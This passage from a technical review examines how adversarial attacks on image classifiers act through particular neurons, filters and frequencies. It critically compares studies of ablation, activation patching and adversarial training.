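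They rank neurons by how much these values differ between faulty and normal behaviour. To find a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a network predict a class of the attacker's choice, they run the same triggered image through the network before and after the backdoor was planted. Locating the suspicious neurons took between 4 and 12 seconds in three image classifiers. They then adjusted the weights of the highest-ranked neurons and compared the result with adjusting random or lowest-ranked ones. The table gives the reduction in each fault:

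| Fault | Highest-ranked neurons | Random neurons | Lowest-ranked neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor, VGG-13 | 99.1% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| FGSM attack, VGG-13 | 95.0% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| Racial bias, small network for census data | 90.8% | 36.4% | 16.7% |

For the two image classifiers, whether the repair worked at all depended on which neurons were chosen. In the census network, repairing even random neurons achieved part of the effect, so a successful repair alone doesn't prove that the ranking found the source of a fault. The FGSM result is also limited because Sun and colleagues created the attacked images before the repair. Repairing the highest-ranked neurons can correct the errors on those images, but an adaptive attack might cause new errors through other neurons.

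## Do attacks work through a small number of neurons?

A single attack can depend on very few neurons. Removing 16 of the 17,216 filters in one network was enough to stop an attack. But the network remained vulnerable to an attacker who knew which filters were missing, because a new perturbation could work through others. Attacks on standard networks therefore seem to use a few easily exploited filters, even though others would also work. Whether adversarial training changes this is largely unknown.

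### What each test can establish

Studies that look for the responsible neurons use different tests, and the results can conflict even for the same network:

| Test | Procedure | What a clear result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Compare a neuron's activations on clean and attacked images | The attack changes the neuron |
| Ablation | Fix the neuron's output, then run the attacked image | The attack needed the neuron |
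| Isolated perturbation | Run the clean image, but give the neuron its activation from the attacked image | The change in this neuron is enough to cause an error |
| Restoration | Run the attacked image, but give the neuron its activation from the clean image | The attack needed the change in this neuron |

Suppose an attack shifts the activations of two neurons, and either shift alone would flip the prediction. Isolated perturbation, which applies one shift at a time, flips the prediction for both neurons. Restoration, which undoes one shift at a time, corrects the prediction for neither, because the remaining shift still causes the error. If the prediction flips only when both neurons shift, isolated perturbation has no effect on the prediction, while restoring either neuron corrects it.

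Correlation is the weakest evidence, because a neuron's response can change a lot without affecting the prediction. *Visual Analytics of Neuron Vulnerability to Adversarial Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes such a neuron in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18. It responded to the face in clean images of cats, but to the feet after PGD had changed the prediction to "dog". Li, Wang and colleagues interpret this as the attack misleading the neuron. But the network pools each neuron's activation map into a single number before it computes the class scores, and this neuron's contribution was about the same on the clean and attacked images, so its shift from face to feet can't have done much to change the prediction.

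### Sixteen filters in Inception-v3

Ghorbani and Zou used Shapley values, which credit each filter with its average contribution over many orders of removal, to find the filters that a PGD attack depends on. The attack took 30 steps with a budget of 16/255 and tried to make Inception-v3 predict a randomly chosen class for each image. They ranked the filters by their contribution to this score:

V = attack success rate − accuracy on clean images

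Each filter's value is its contribution to attack success minus its contribution to accuracy on clean images, so the filters with the highest values help the attack much more than they help the network on clean images.

Fixing the outputs of the top 16 filters at their averages cut the attack's success rate from nearly 100% to 0.1%, the rate expected from random guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Accuracy on unattacked images fell only from 74% to 67%. The network also correctly recognised a large share of the attacked images again.

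These filters are mostly not the ones that matter most for clean images, since removing the 20 most important filters for clean images leaves an accuracy of 8%. Across all filters, the rank correlation between the two sets of Shapley values was only 0.3. Ghorbani and Zou take this to mean that filters interact differently on attacked images. But the correlation is low partly because the score subtracts clean accuracy, which lowers the value of every filter that clean accuracy depends on. Sampling error lowers the correlation further. Ranking filters by attack success alone would give a fairer comparison.

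They ran the same test with conductance, the gradient-based ranking. They had to remove 20 filters to reduce the attack's success as much, and clean accuracy fell to 53.2%. The Shapley ranking thus found a smaller set of filters whose removal hurt clean accuracy less. But unless the two sets largely overlap, the 16 filters aren't the only ones whose removal weakens the attack this much.

The main limitation is that Ghorbani and Zou computed the perturbations for the complete network and then tested them on the network without the 16 filters. They acknowledge that a white-box attack computed for the reduced network still works, and that removing the filters is therefore not an effective defence against such attacks.

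An invented example shows how both results can be true. Suppose a wrong class needs 10 more points to win. The original perturbation adds 14 points through one group of filters and 2 through another. If we remove the first group, only 2 points remain and the attack fails. But an attacker who knows about the removal can aim the whole perturbation budget at the second group, which might then add 12 points, enough for the attack to succeed. The original attack relied mostly on the first group because that was the easiest way to add points.

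A targeted attack is also easy to break because it fails unless the network predicts the chosen class. Almost any substantial change to the network might disrupt perturbations tuned to the original weights. To measure how much of the effect is specific to the top 16 filters, one could remove 16 others that lower clean accuracy by the same seven points and test the network on the same attacked images.

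Some evidence suggests that these filters matter for more than one set of perturbations. Ghorbani and Zou also tested attacks computed on other architectures, which succeeded 37% less often on average against the reduced network than against the complete one. These attacks weren't used to rank the filters, so perturbations computed on different networks apparently act through some of the same filters. However, these attackers didn't know that the filters had been removed either.

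### Sensitive neurons are also useful ones

Ghorbani and Zou's method tends to give high ranks to filters that the network can work without. Zhang and colleagues instead ranked neurons by sensitivity, the average change in activation under attack, and found that the most sensitive neurons are important to how the network works.

The neurons that changed most under targeted PGD tended to contribute most to the wrong class's score. The rank correlation between the two averaged 0.43 in the standard VGG-16. It was similar in a standard ResNet-18 trained on 200 ImageNet classes, where it exceeded 0.40 for more than half the classes and 0.35 for more than 85% of them.

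Sensitivity and importance are correlated partly because both are calculated from the neuron's activation on the attacked image. Sensitivity is the difference between that activation and the one on the clean image, while importance is the attacked activation times a weight. If a neuron's activation is 0 on the clean image and 3 on the attacked one, the 3 raises both measures. Multiplying the weight by the change in activation would measure more directly how much the neuron contributes to the error.

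Zhang and colleagues also compared lists of the most sensitive and the most important neurons, using a similarity score based on how many edits turn one list into the other. On CIFAR-10 the score averaged 0.55, where 1 means identical lists. If both lists contain 20 neurons, the published formula gives 0.5 even when they have none in common, so an average of 0.55 may reflect little agreement. One class scored 0.46, below this minimum, so either the calculation differed from the formula or the lists had different lengths. The rank correlation is therefore the more reliable result.

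*Adversarial Robustness in Deep Learning* (2022) reports a similar link for FGSM in the first layer of a ResNet-50. A filter counts as fragile if removing it lowers accuracy by more than average. As the perturbations got larger, it became more common for the fragile filters' outputs to change more than the others'. Longer training made the split between fragile and other filters more even. This evidence is also correlational, and the size of a filter's weights could explain the link. A filter with large weights passes on more of any perturbation, and removing it may also lower accuracy more.

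To test for a causal effect, Zhang and colleagues weakened the most sensitive 10% of neurons in the standard VGG-16 by multiplying their outputs by a factor β between 0 and 1. For comparison, they weakened the same number of randomly chosen less sensitive neurons and averaged the results over three draws. They measured accuracy on clean images, on images with random noise, and on images attacked with FGSM and two versions of PGD.

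At β = 0.95, clean accuracy was similar whichever neurons Zhang and colleagues weakened, but weakening the sensitive ones left the network more robust than weakening the less sensitive ones. At lower values of β, it left the network less robust. Clean accuracy collapsed at a β of about 0.7 when they weakened the sensitive neurons, and a network that can no longer classify clean images can't classify attacked ones either. Weakening the less sensitive neurons by the same factor had little effect. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the sensitive neurons are responsible for both clean accuracy and robustness, and that there is a trade-off between the two.

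The comparison exaggerates how special these neurons are, though. Raw sensitivity depends on scale, so the most sensitive neurons are probably also among the most active. At β = 0.7, a neuron with an activation of 5 loses 1.5, while one with an activation of 0.1 loses 0.03. Choosing comparison neurons with the same average activation but lower sensitivity would separate the effect of sensitivity from the effect of activation size. The gain at β = 0.95 is also weak evidence of real robustness unless the attacker recomputes the perturbations for the network with reduced activations.

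Both experiments intervene on neurons that attacks use. Ghorbani and Zou could remove 16 filters with a moderate loss of clean accuracy because their score penalised filters that clean accuracy depends on. Ranking by sensitivity has no such penalty, so it also selects neurons that the network needs.

### Three channels out of sixteen

Ablation removes a neuron's normal function along with any change the attack causes in it. Coppola and Lee (2024), in *Investigating and Unmasking Feature-Level Vulnerabilities of CNNs to Adversarial Perturbations*, avoided this by isolating the change. They ran a clean image and its attacked version through a network and saved the first layer's output for each. They then replaced a few channels of the clean output with the attacked versions and ran the rest of the network on the mixture. They used only images that the network classified correctly, so accuracy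 started at 100%.

The main network was a standard ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, with 16 channels in its first layer. The attack was Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with a budget of 8/255. Replacing a single channel lowered accuracy by up to 19 points, and replacing three lowered it by up to 98 points, almost as much as attacking the whole image. Most of the 560 possible sets of three channels had only a small effect.

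The number of channels an attack needs varies with the network and the task. One EfficientNetV2, trained to classify a small subset of ImageNet, has 32 channels in its first layer. Replacing just four of them with the same channels from the attacked image lowered accuracy by more than 50 percentage points for the most harmful sets of four. In a small network that told handwritten 3s from 7s, serious errors appeared only when almost half of the 16 channels came from the attacked image.

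Changing a few early channels can evidently make a network fail, presumably because later layers amplify the changes. But the mixture is artificial, because no real image makes three channels respond as if to an attacked picture and the other 13 as if to a clean one. Some of the errors may come from this mismatch, and replacing the same channels with their outputs for an equally strong random perturbation would help measure how many.

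Coppola and Lee repeated the experiment on the ResNet-20 with the Carlini-Wagner attack and with HopSkipJump, a black-box attack. With both attacks, accuracy fell sharply only after they replaced nearly all 16 channels.

This may be because the two attacks change the prediction by a smaller margin, rather than because they are spread across many more channels. Auto-PGD raises the loss as far as its budget allows, so it often pushes an image well past the point where the prediction changes. The other two attacks look for the smallest change that works, so they stop just past that point. Suppose the prediction flips when a wrong class gains 1 point, and three channels carry 30% of the effect of any attack. If Auto-PGD adds 5 points in total, those channels alone add 1.5, which is enough to flip the prediction. If the Carlini-Wagner attack adds 1.05 points, they add only about 0.3, which is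 not enough. Auto-PGD would then still work when the other channels are clean and the Carlini-Wagner attack would not, even though both are equally concentrated.

The effects on the class scores fit this explanation. Coppola and Lee measured how much each set of three channels changed the scores, and the sets ranked nearly the same for all three attacks. The number of channels needed to break a network therefore depends on the strength of the attack as well as on how concentrated it is.

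Coppola and Lee also found that channels whose filters have larger weights tend to do more damage. Weight size alone can't explain why the network fails, because later layers can offset a difference in scale. Coppola and Lee call for tests on more networks.

### Restoring one neuron at a time

In *What Can Activation Patching Tell Us About Adversarial Examples?*, a student project at Stanford, Rathi and Yu attacked 256 ImageNet images using PGD with randomly chosen target classes. They ran the attacked images through GoogLeNet, a 22-layer network, and restored each filter's activation, one filter at a time, to its value on the clean image.

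Their measure starts from D, the score of the correct class minus the score of the target class:

patch effect = ( D after restoring − D under attack ) / ( D on the clean image − D under attack )

An effect of 1 means restoring the filter undoes the attack completely, and 0 means it changes nothing. If the correct class leads by 10 points on the clean image and trails by 15 under attack, an effect of 0.2 recovers 5 of the 25 points lost, so the correct class still trails by 10.

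For each image, one filter stood out. Its effect exceeded the average filter's by 0.20 on average, whereas a typical filter's effect was about 0.002 in the example Rathi and Yu describe. The top filter usually differed from image to image, with 184 different top filters across the 256 images. When they attacked a single image towards 256 different classes, they found 54 top filters, and when they attacked 256 images towards a single class, they found 87. The top filter therefore depends on both the image and the target class, and they found no universal filter that responds to attacks in general.

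They also searched for small groups of connected filters. Most groups had two or three members and the largest had 11. Restoring a whole group had an average effect of 0.26, only slightly more than the best single filter. In some cases this brought back the right answer, but on average about three quarters of the attack's effect on the scores remained.

Of the top 256 filters, 254 were in the 32nd convolutional layer or later. Rathi and Yu conclude that PGD exploits neurons in late layers and that GoogLeNet processes clean and attacked images similarly in its early layers. This seems to contradict Coppola and Lee, who broke a network by changing three channels in its first layer.

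The two tests measure different things, however. If an attack is stronger than it needs to be, changing a few early channels can be enough to cause an error, while restoring any one of them achieves little because the others still carry the attack. A late filter may feed almost directly into a class score, so restoring it alone has a visible effect. The results don't show that early layers are unaffected. If everything later in the network depends on an early layer, restoring all of that layer's channels would undo the attack entirely, so the informative test would be to restore growing sets of early channels and see how many are needed to undo it.

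### Do different attacks use the same neurons?

Zhang and colleagues compared targeted PGD attacks towards ten classes. For each target, they listed the most sensitive neurons in every layer. They then calculated each layer's overlap by dividing the number of neurons on all ten lists by the number on at least one. Overlap was high in the early layers and low in the late ones, in the VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and in the ResNet-18 on ten ImageNet classes.

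They suggest that early layers detect edges and textures, which all classes share, while late layers detect patterns specific to a class. Attacks targeting different classes would then disturb the same early neurons but different late ones. That is plausible, but some early neurons may have large weights and react strongly to any disturbance. Listing the neurons most sensitive to random noise would test this. If they were the same early neurons, we would learn little about attacks in particular from the overlap.

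Li and colleagues describe how the responses of neurons in late layers depend on the classes involved. In their standard ResNet-18, one neuron responded to the wheels of planes and another to the wheels of cars. When PGD made the network classify a plane as a car, the plane-wheel neuron stopped responding and the car-wheel neuron responded to the plane's wheels. When PGD made it classify a car as a plane, the reverse happened. Li and colleagues selected these neurons because they changed most, so the example doesn't show how common the pattern is.

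The neurons an attack activates also depend on the type of attack. *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors* compares PGD, DeepFool and JSMA by looking at the ten neurons with the highest Shapley values among those each attack activates. A neuron's Shapley value measures how much it contributes to the rise in loss when small random noise disturbs the input. The three attacks shared some of these neurons but mostly activated different ones. In Coppola and Lee's experiment, by contrast, different attacks worked through the same first-layer channels. The depth of the neurons may explain the difference, as it does for attacks with different targets. But the experiments also used different measures, and activating a noise-sensitive neuron doesn't prove that the attack needs it.

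Some attacks target a layer's activations instead of the prediction. In *NAT*, Nakka and Alahi (2025) examined one that trains a generator network to perturb images so that the activations in a middle layer of VGG-16 move as far as possible from their clean values. About 424 of the layer's 512 neurons (83%) were largely unaffected. One neuron's activation changed far more than the rest, and a handful changed moderately. The eight most affected neurons all responded to circular textures, and the generator added nearly the same circular pattern to every image.

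The attack's objective probably contributes to this concentration, because the attack maximizes the squared distance between clean and attacked activations. Changing one neuron's activation by 10 adds 100 to the objective, whereas changing ten neurons' activations by 1 each adds only 10. PGD on the classification loss doesn't have this bias, so the 83% may not be typical of attacks.

Nakka and Alahi then trained a separate generator to disturb each of the 512 neurons and kept the 40 that worked best against other networks. The best one changed the predictions of 16 convolutional networks on 84.0% of images on average, compared with 71.5% for the attack on the whole layer. An attacker who could try ten of these generators on each image succeeded on 93.9% of images. Generators aimed at different neurons thus succeeded on different images, which fits the finding that blocking 16 filters leaves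 other routes open. But each generator could also disturb neurons other than its target, so its success doesn't show that the error passes through only one neuron.

### The missing comparison with adversarially trained networks

All of these interventions used standard networks. No published study appears to have computed Shapley values for neurons in both a standard and an adversarially trained network, so it is unclear whether adversarial training makes attacks depend on more neurons or only on different ones.

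Several related studies assign Shapley values to parts of the input, so they don't show which neurons an attack works through. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting Attributions and Interactions of Adversarial Attacks*, calculated how much the perturbation in each region of an image contributes to an attack. They also split perturbations into groups of pixels that act largely independently, and found more such groups in the foreground of the image for adversarially trained networks than for standard ones. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness* (2021) also deals with input variables. *Desensitizing for Improving Corruption Robustness in Point Cloud Classification through Adversarial Training* (2025) uses Shapley values for the points of a three-dimensional shape during adversarial training.

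Sensitivity is a partial substitute. In Zhang and colleagues' adversarially trained VGG-16, the most sensitive 10% of neurons still stood out from the rest in the layers they plotted, which suggests that attacks still disturb some neurons more than others after adversarial training. It doesn't show whether the remaining errors depend on those neurons. Yan and colleagues found roughly 150 channels that were too active in an adversarially trained ResNet-18. This suggests that the remaining weakness could be spread widely, but the evidence is also correlational.

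A direct comparison would require training the same architecture with standard and adversarial training, then ranking each network's neurons by their contribution to attack success. The attacks should succeed about equally often on both networks, because otherwise the neurons' contributions would add up to more in one network than in the other. Matching the success rates on Zhang and colleagues' networks would require different perturbation budgets, because PGD at 2/255 fools the standard VGG-16 more often than PGD at 8/255 fools the adversarially trained one.

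The attacker should also recompute the perturbations after every removal, because otherwise the ranking would again identify only the neurons that carry one fixed set of perturbations. With 20-step PGD, each measurement would then take 20 forward and backward passes plus a final forward pass, rather than just one forward pass. That is hard to do for all 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, but more realistic for the 512 channels in the last block of a ResNet-18.

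## What do neurons respond to after adversarial training?

After adversarial training, neurons respond more to patterns that people can recognise and less to faint patterns that an attacker can easily reverse. The evidence is strongest for whole networks. The evidence for single neurons is mostly pictures, and one of the main comparisons reused attacks computed for the networks before adversarial training.

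### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number, such as how furry the image looks. They scale each feature to an average of zero and a variance of one. In a task with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if its sign tends to match the label, so that for some ρ > 0

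average over (x, y) of [ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ

A useful feature is robust if it still tends to match the label after the worst permitted perturbation, so that for some γ > 0

average over (x, y) of [ min over permitted δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

A non-robust feature is useful on clean images but not under attack. Suppose y · f averages 0.8 for one feature and 0.4 for another, and an attack can lower either average by 0.6. Under attack, the first feature still averages 0.2, so it is robust. The second averages −0.2, so it tends to point to the wrong class.

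Standard training uses both features, because both help on clean images. Adversarial training computes the loss on attacked images, where the second feature does harm, so the network learns to rely on it less. That would also explain part of the drop in accuracy on clean images, since the network gives up useful information. Ilyas and colleagues treat the activations in the layer just before the class scores as the features a deep network uses.

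### Learning from wrong labels

To test whether non-robust features are useful, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which only those features matched the labels. For each training image, they picked a target class at random, perturbed the image slightly until a standard network assigned it to that class, and changed the label to the target. A picture that still looked like a cat might be labeled "truck". They then trained a new network on these images and tested it on clean images with correct labels.

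In a second version, the target class depended on the original class, so every cat might become a "deer". The other dataset, Restricted ImageNet, sorts part of ImageNet into nine groups of animals, such as dogs and birds.

| Training set | Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on clean Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked images, random target | 63.3% | 87.9% |
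| Attacked images, target fixed by class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

A network that used only the features people see in these images would learn nothing from the random labels and get about 10% on CIFAR-10. The 63.3% accuracy means that the perturbations contained patterns that also occur in clean images of the target class. Some of these patterns could be faint traces of robust features, and Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that a small amount of this leakage occurs. But leakage can't explain the second version of the experiment, where a network that learned what a cat looks like would label clean cats "deer", because accuracy was still over four times chance.

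The reverse experiment started from an adversarially trained network. For each training image, the pixels of an unrelated image were adjusted until the network's last layer before the class scores responded almost as it did to the training image. The adjusted image should contain the features this network uses and few other useful ones. A network given standard training on these images was somewhat robust, while one trained on images made the same way with a standard network had almost no robustness.

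Training on the filtered images gives robustness only to small perturbations. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 with targeted PGD. At a perturbation size of 3/255, the network trained on the filtered images classified 42.2% of images correctly, compared with 3.7% for a standard network. At 8/255 its accuracy fell to 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network. Filtering the images evidently can't replace attacking the network during training, because a network can find new non-robust features in the filtered images.

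### Attacks that use no feature of the data

Some attacks work without any feature that helps on clean images. Crawford and colleagues call the resulting images adversarial bugs, and regard them as blind spots of one particular set of weights. To identify them, they train four more copies of the network from different random starting weights. The copies should learn much the same useful features but have different blind spots. The score for an attacked image is

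feature use = (distance between the copies' predictions for x and x') / (typical distance between clean images of the two classes)

A score near 1 means that the copies assign the attacked image to a different class. A score near 0 means that they respond to it almost as they did to the original image, so the attack works only on the original network.

Two checks support the measure. Crawford and colleagues repeated the wrong-label experiment with attacks they designed to leave the copies unaffected. Accuracy on clean images was 11.3% with random targets and 7.8% with fixed ones, about the level of guessing. These attacks were also fragile. After a random flip, crop, rotation or colour change, 86% of the images returned to their original class, while 95% of ordinary PGD images kept the target class.

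The table gives the share of successful PGD attacks with a score below 0.10, for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10:

| Budget | Standard network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | not reported |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | not reported |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | not reported | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | not reported | 3.5% |

In both networks, weak attacks often rely on bugs, and strong ones almost always change useful features. Bugs account for a larger share of successful attacks in the adversarially trained network at 8/255, but attacks succeed less often there, so attacks that rely on bugs succeed on at most 14% of all images. In the standard network at 3/255, they succeed on more than a third.

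Crawford and colleagues also measured how large a perturbation must be to change the useful features. The average was about 3/255 for the standard network and 13/255 for the adversarially trained one, which is good evidence that adversarial training changes which features a network uses. Sharpness-aware minimization, which perturbs the weights during training instead of the images, cut the share of bugs at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8% but left the average at 3/255. This suggests that bugs and easily changed useful features are at least partly separate weaknesses.

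Crawford and colleagues note that the distinction between bugs and useful features is not sharp. A useful feature that only the original network had learned would also count as a bug, because the copies wouldn't react to it.

### The images that activate a neuron most

If standard networks rely on non-robust features, a neuron that appears to detect an object may respond to something else. Dong, Su and colleagues (2017) tested this on ImageNet in *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples*. They attacked each of 50,000 images towards ten wrong classes, with perturbations designed to fool an AlexNet, a VGG-16 and a ResNet-18 at once. For every neuron, they compared the 500 real images that activated it most with the 5,000 attacked images that activated it most.

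One neuron in the standard VGG-16 responded to birds' heads in real images. In attacked images, its activation followed the predicted class instead of the content of the image. It responded to a variety of objects, most of which the network had misclassified as birds, but not to attacked pictures of actual birds.

A specialised neuron is one whose top real images, the ones that activate it most strongly, come from a few closely related classes. Before adversarial training, the more specialised a neuron was, the less the true classes of its top attacked images resembled the classes of its top real images, and the more the attacker's target classes resembled them. After adversarial training, the true classes matched well and the target classes matched poorly, even for specialised neurons.

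The layer as a whole changed in the same direction. In the last convolutional layer of the standard VGG-16, attacked images were 1.26 times as far from real images of their true class as the real images were from one another. Adversarial training reduced this ratio to 0.99.

Ordinary adversarial training might steady the neurons less, because Dong and colleagues added a term to the loss that penalises any difference between clean and attacked activations in that layer. They also reused the attacked images computed for the original networks. The retrained VGG-16 classified 45.7% of those correctly, but only 10.2% of FGSM images at about 5/255. Its bird neuron may therefore be much less reliable when an attack targets the retrained network.

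### Drawing what a neuron responds to

Researchers can also create an image for a neuron. They start from noise or a photograph and repeatedly adjust the pixels to raise that neuron's activation:

x' = x₀ + δ, with δ chosen to maximise aⱼ(x₀ + δ)

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, did this for neurons in the layer before the class scores of two ResNet-50s, one given standard training and the other adversarial training. They used Restricted ImageNet and found nearly the same results on the full ImageNet.

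With the standard network, the activation rose easily, but the image often still resembled the starting image or showed patterns with no clear meaning. The adversarially trained network produced recognisable patterns, such as stripes or red limbs. For a given neuron, the same pattern appeared from different starting images and also occurred in the real images that activated the neuron most.

Non-robust features would explain the difference. If a faint pattern is enough to activate a neuron strongly, the procedure finds that pattern first and can raise the activation without producing anything visible. Adversarial training makes the network less sensitive to faint patterns, so only a larger change to the image raises the activation much. Other researchers had obtained clearer pictures from standard networks by favouring smooth or natural-looking images, but this makes it hard to tell how much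 of a picture comes from the network.

A test on the whole layer supports the same conclusion. Engstrom and colleagues adjusted one image until the network represented it like another, much as Klabunde and colleagues did later. A small change was enough for the standard network, but the adversarially trained network required a change far larger than the perturbations used in training.

This evidence is mostly visual, and Engstrom and colleagues don't report what share of neurons produced a recognisable picture. A clear picture also doesn't show that a neuron represents only one feature, which matters for the rival explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*.

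### Shape and texture

Standard convolutional networks trained on ImageNet rely heavily on texture, such as the pattern of an animal's fur. Zhang and Zhu tested whether adversarial training shifts this reliance towards shape. They trained ResNet-18s on clean or attacked images, then tested the networks on altered images, counting only those that the network had classified correctly before they were altered.

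Two of the alterations damage texture but keep most outlines. Stylising repaints a photograph in the manner of a randomly chosen painting, and saturation pushes every pixel value towards 0 or 1. The third alteration cuts the image into squares and shuffles them, which destroys large shapes but keeps texture. Here are the results on Caltech-256, a collection of photographs of 257 kinds of objects:

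| Test images | Standard network | Undertrained standard network | Adversarially trained network, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, all images | 83.3% | 69.0% | 66.4% |
| Stylised | 16.8% | 9.8% | 19.8% |
| Strongly saturated | 20.0% | 23.1% | 51.9% |
| Shuffled, 2 × 2 squares | 84.8% | 75.6% | 58.1% |
| Shuffled, 4 × 4 squares | 51.5% | 33.4% | 20.1% |

The undertrained network is a useful control because its clean accuracy is close to the adversarially trained network's. It performs much worse under saturation and much better under shuffling than the adversarially trained network, so lower clean accuracy alone doesn't explain the results.

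On stylised Caltech-256 images, the adversarially trained network scores only three points higher than the standard one. The gap is wider on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small images in 200 classes, where the adversarially trained network scores 18.8% and the standard one 7.3%.

A Tiny ImageNet network trained with FGSM at 8/255 did not become robust, classifying only 0.01% of PGD images correctly. Its accuracy on saturated images was also low, at 5.8%, compared with 34.0% for the PGD-trained network and 1.9% for the standard one. This suggests that tolerance of saturation accompanies robustness. But the same network scored 15.1% on stylised images, so a network can become less dependent on texture without resisting PGD.

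### Shapley values for frequencies

Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from broad shading (low frequencies) to detail that changes from one pixel to the next (high frequencies). Fine texture consists mostly of high frequencies. In *Rethinking and Improving Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Chen, Ren and Yan (2022) calculated how much each frequency contributes to the score of the correct class.

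One method computes Shapley values for an image's frequencies instead of for neurons. For each set of frequencies, it rebuilds the image from those frequencies alone, keeping the original average brightness, and records the network's score for the correct class.

In a standard ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, low frequencies in clean images clearly raised the correct class's score, while high frequencies had an average effect close to zero. Under a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255, the high frequencies clearly lowered the score. In the adversarially trained network, the effect of high frequencies stayed near zero on both clean and attacked images, and low frequencies still raised the score.

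Chen, Ren and Yan conclude that adversarial training gains robustness by giving up high-frequency information. For clean images, the averages don't establish this, because they are close to zero in both networks. The paper also describes the standard network first as barely using high frequencies and later as benefiting from them remarkably.

Large contributions that help on some images and hurt on others can average out to nearly zero. Absolute values don't cancel in this way, and Chen, Ren and Yan report them by class for the standard network. The more high frequencies mattered to that network for a class, the less accurate the adversarially trained network was on attacked images of that class, with a correlation of −0.88 across the ten classes. This fits their account, but comparing the absolute values in both networks would test it directly.

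Removing high frequencies from the images doesn't help either. Combining this with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, lowered the network's best accuracy under AutoAttack from 47.9% to 45.5%.

### Are adversarial perturbations high-frequency?

Adversarial training affects CIFAR-10 networks differently from Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet networks. In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) measured which frequencies of a perturbation affect a network's output most. Standard CIFAR-10 networks were most sensitive to high frequencies, and adversarial training shifted this sensitivity to lower ones. Standard Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet networks were already most sensitive to low to middle frequencies, and adversarial training only concentrated their sensitivity further in that range.

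Attacks restricted to a single frequency gave similar results. On CIFAR-10, high-frequency attacks worked best against the standard network and low-frequency attacks worked best against the adversarially trained network. On the other two datasets, adversarial training improved robustness at all frequencies but did not reverse whether high- or low-frequency attacks worked better.

The frequencies a network needs to learn the task also differ between datasets. Maiya and colleagues divided the spectrum into 64 frequencies and removed 90% of the lowest 16 during training. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on Tiny ImageNet and 35% on ImageNet. Removing the highest 16 made almost no difference except on CIFAR-10.

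The frequencies at which an attack lowers accuracy also depend on the network's architecture. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, blurred attacked images to remove their high frequencies, then restored the frequencies step by step. For standard convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, accuracy rose to about 40% as the images became clearer, then fell to zero as the higher frequencies of the perturbation returned. For vision transformers, accuracy began to fall at low and middle frequencies.

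Filtering out middle and high frequencies may make convolutional networks less vulnerable to adversarial attacks. But even the best filter left accuracy near 40%, and the attacker didn't take the filter into account. An adaptive attack could put the perturbation into the frequencies that remain.

Low- and middle-frequency perturbations caused most of the loss in accuracy in adversarially trained convolutional networks. This agrees with the CIFAR-10 results of Maiya and colleagues and of Chen, Ren and Yan. Chen, Yang and colleagues didn't test adversarially trained transformers. Standard transformers are already vulnerable at lower frequencies, so adversarial training may not shift their vulnerability as it does in convolutional networks.

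### Interactions among groups of pixels

Frequencies describe how fine a pattern is but not how much of the image the network has to combine to recognise it. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness* addresses this by applying the measure for pairs of neurons to pairs of image regions. For two regions i and j and a set S of other visible regions, the interaction is

Δv(i, j, S) = v(S with i and j) − v(S with i) − v(S with j) + v(S)

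Here v is the log probability of the correct class when average values replace all other regions. The number of regions in S is called the order. A low-order interaction depends on few other regions, whereas a high-order one depends on most of the image. Calculating this for every pixel would take too long, so the researchers used grid cells as the regions.

One study compared standard and adversarially trained versions of several ImageNet networks under PGD attacks, adjusted to change the networks' scores by a similar amount. The attacks mainly disturbed high-order interactions, which are interactions between image regions when most of the other regions are visible. In a standard ResNet-18, the average interaction with 95% of the regions visible fell from 0.01 to −0.059, while interactions with less than half visible changed little. Low- and middle-order interactions accounted for more of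 the attack's effect in adversarially trained networks than in standard ones.

The researchers also measured how consistently two regions push towards the same class across contexts. They divided the absolute value of the average interaction by the average absolute value, so interactions of 2, 1 and 1 in three contexts score 1, while 2, −1 and −1 score 0. Adversarially trained networks scored higher, especially at low orders. The researchers suggest this is because small patterns in these networks belong more clearly to one class. If a network strongly associates a bird's head with "bird", an attacker will struggle to make it part of a larger pattern for "bicycle".

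However, high-order interactions are more sensitive partly because of how they are measured. A context with 95% of the regions contains about 95% of the perturbation, while one with 10% contains about 10%. The paper gives this as the theoretical reason for the result. Comparing the attack with random noise that changes the scores by the same amount would help show whether attacks specifically target large patterns.

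The paper also argues that adversarially trained networks learn local shapes instead of the outline of the whole object. Zhang and Zhu's shuffling test only partly supports this. Cutting an image into four squares and shuffling them leaves many local shapes intact, yet the adversarially trained network misclassified 42% of the images it had previously classified correctly, compared with 15% for the standard network. The adversarially trained network must therefore also depend on shapes large enough to cross the cuts, or on how the parts are arranged.

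## Does adversarial training reduce the number of features that share neurons?

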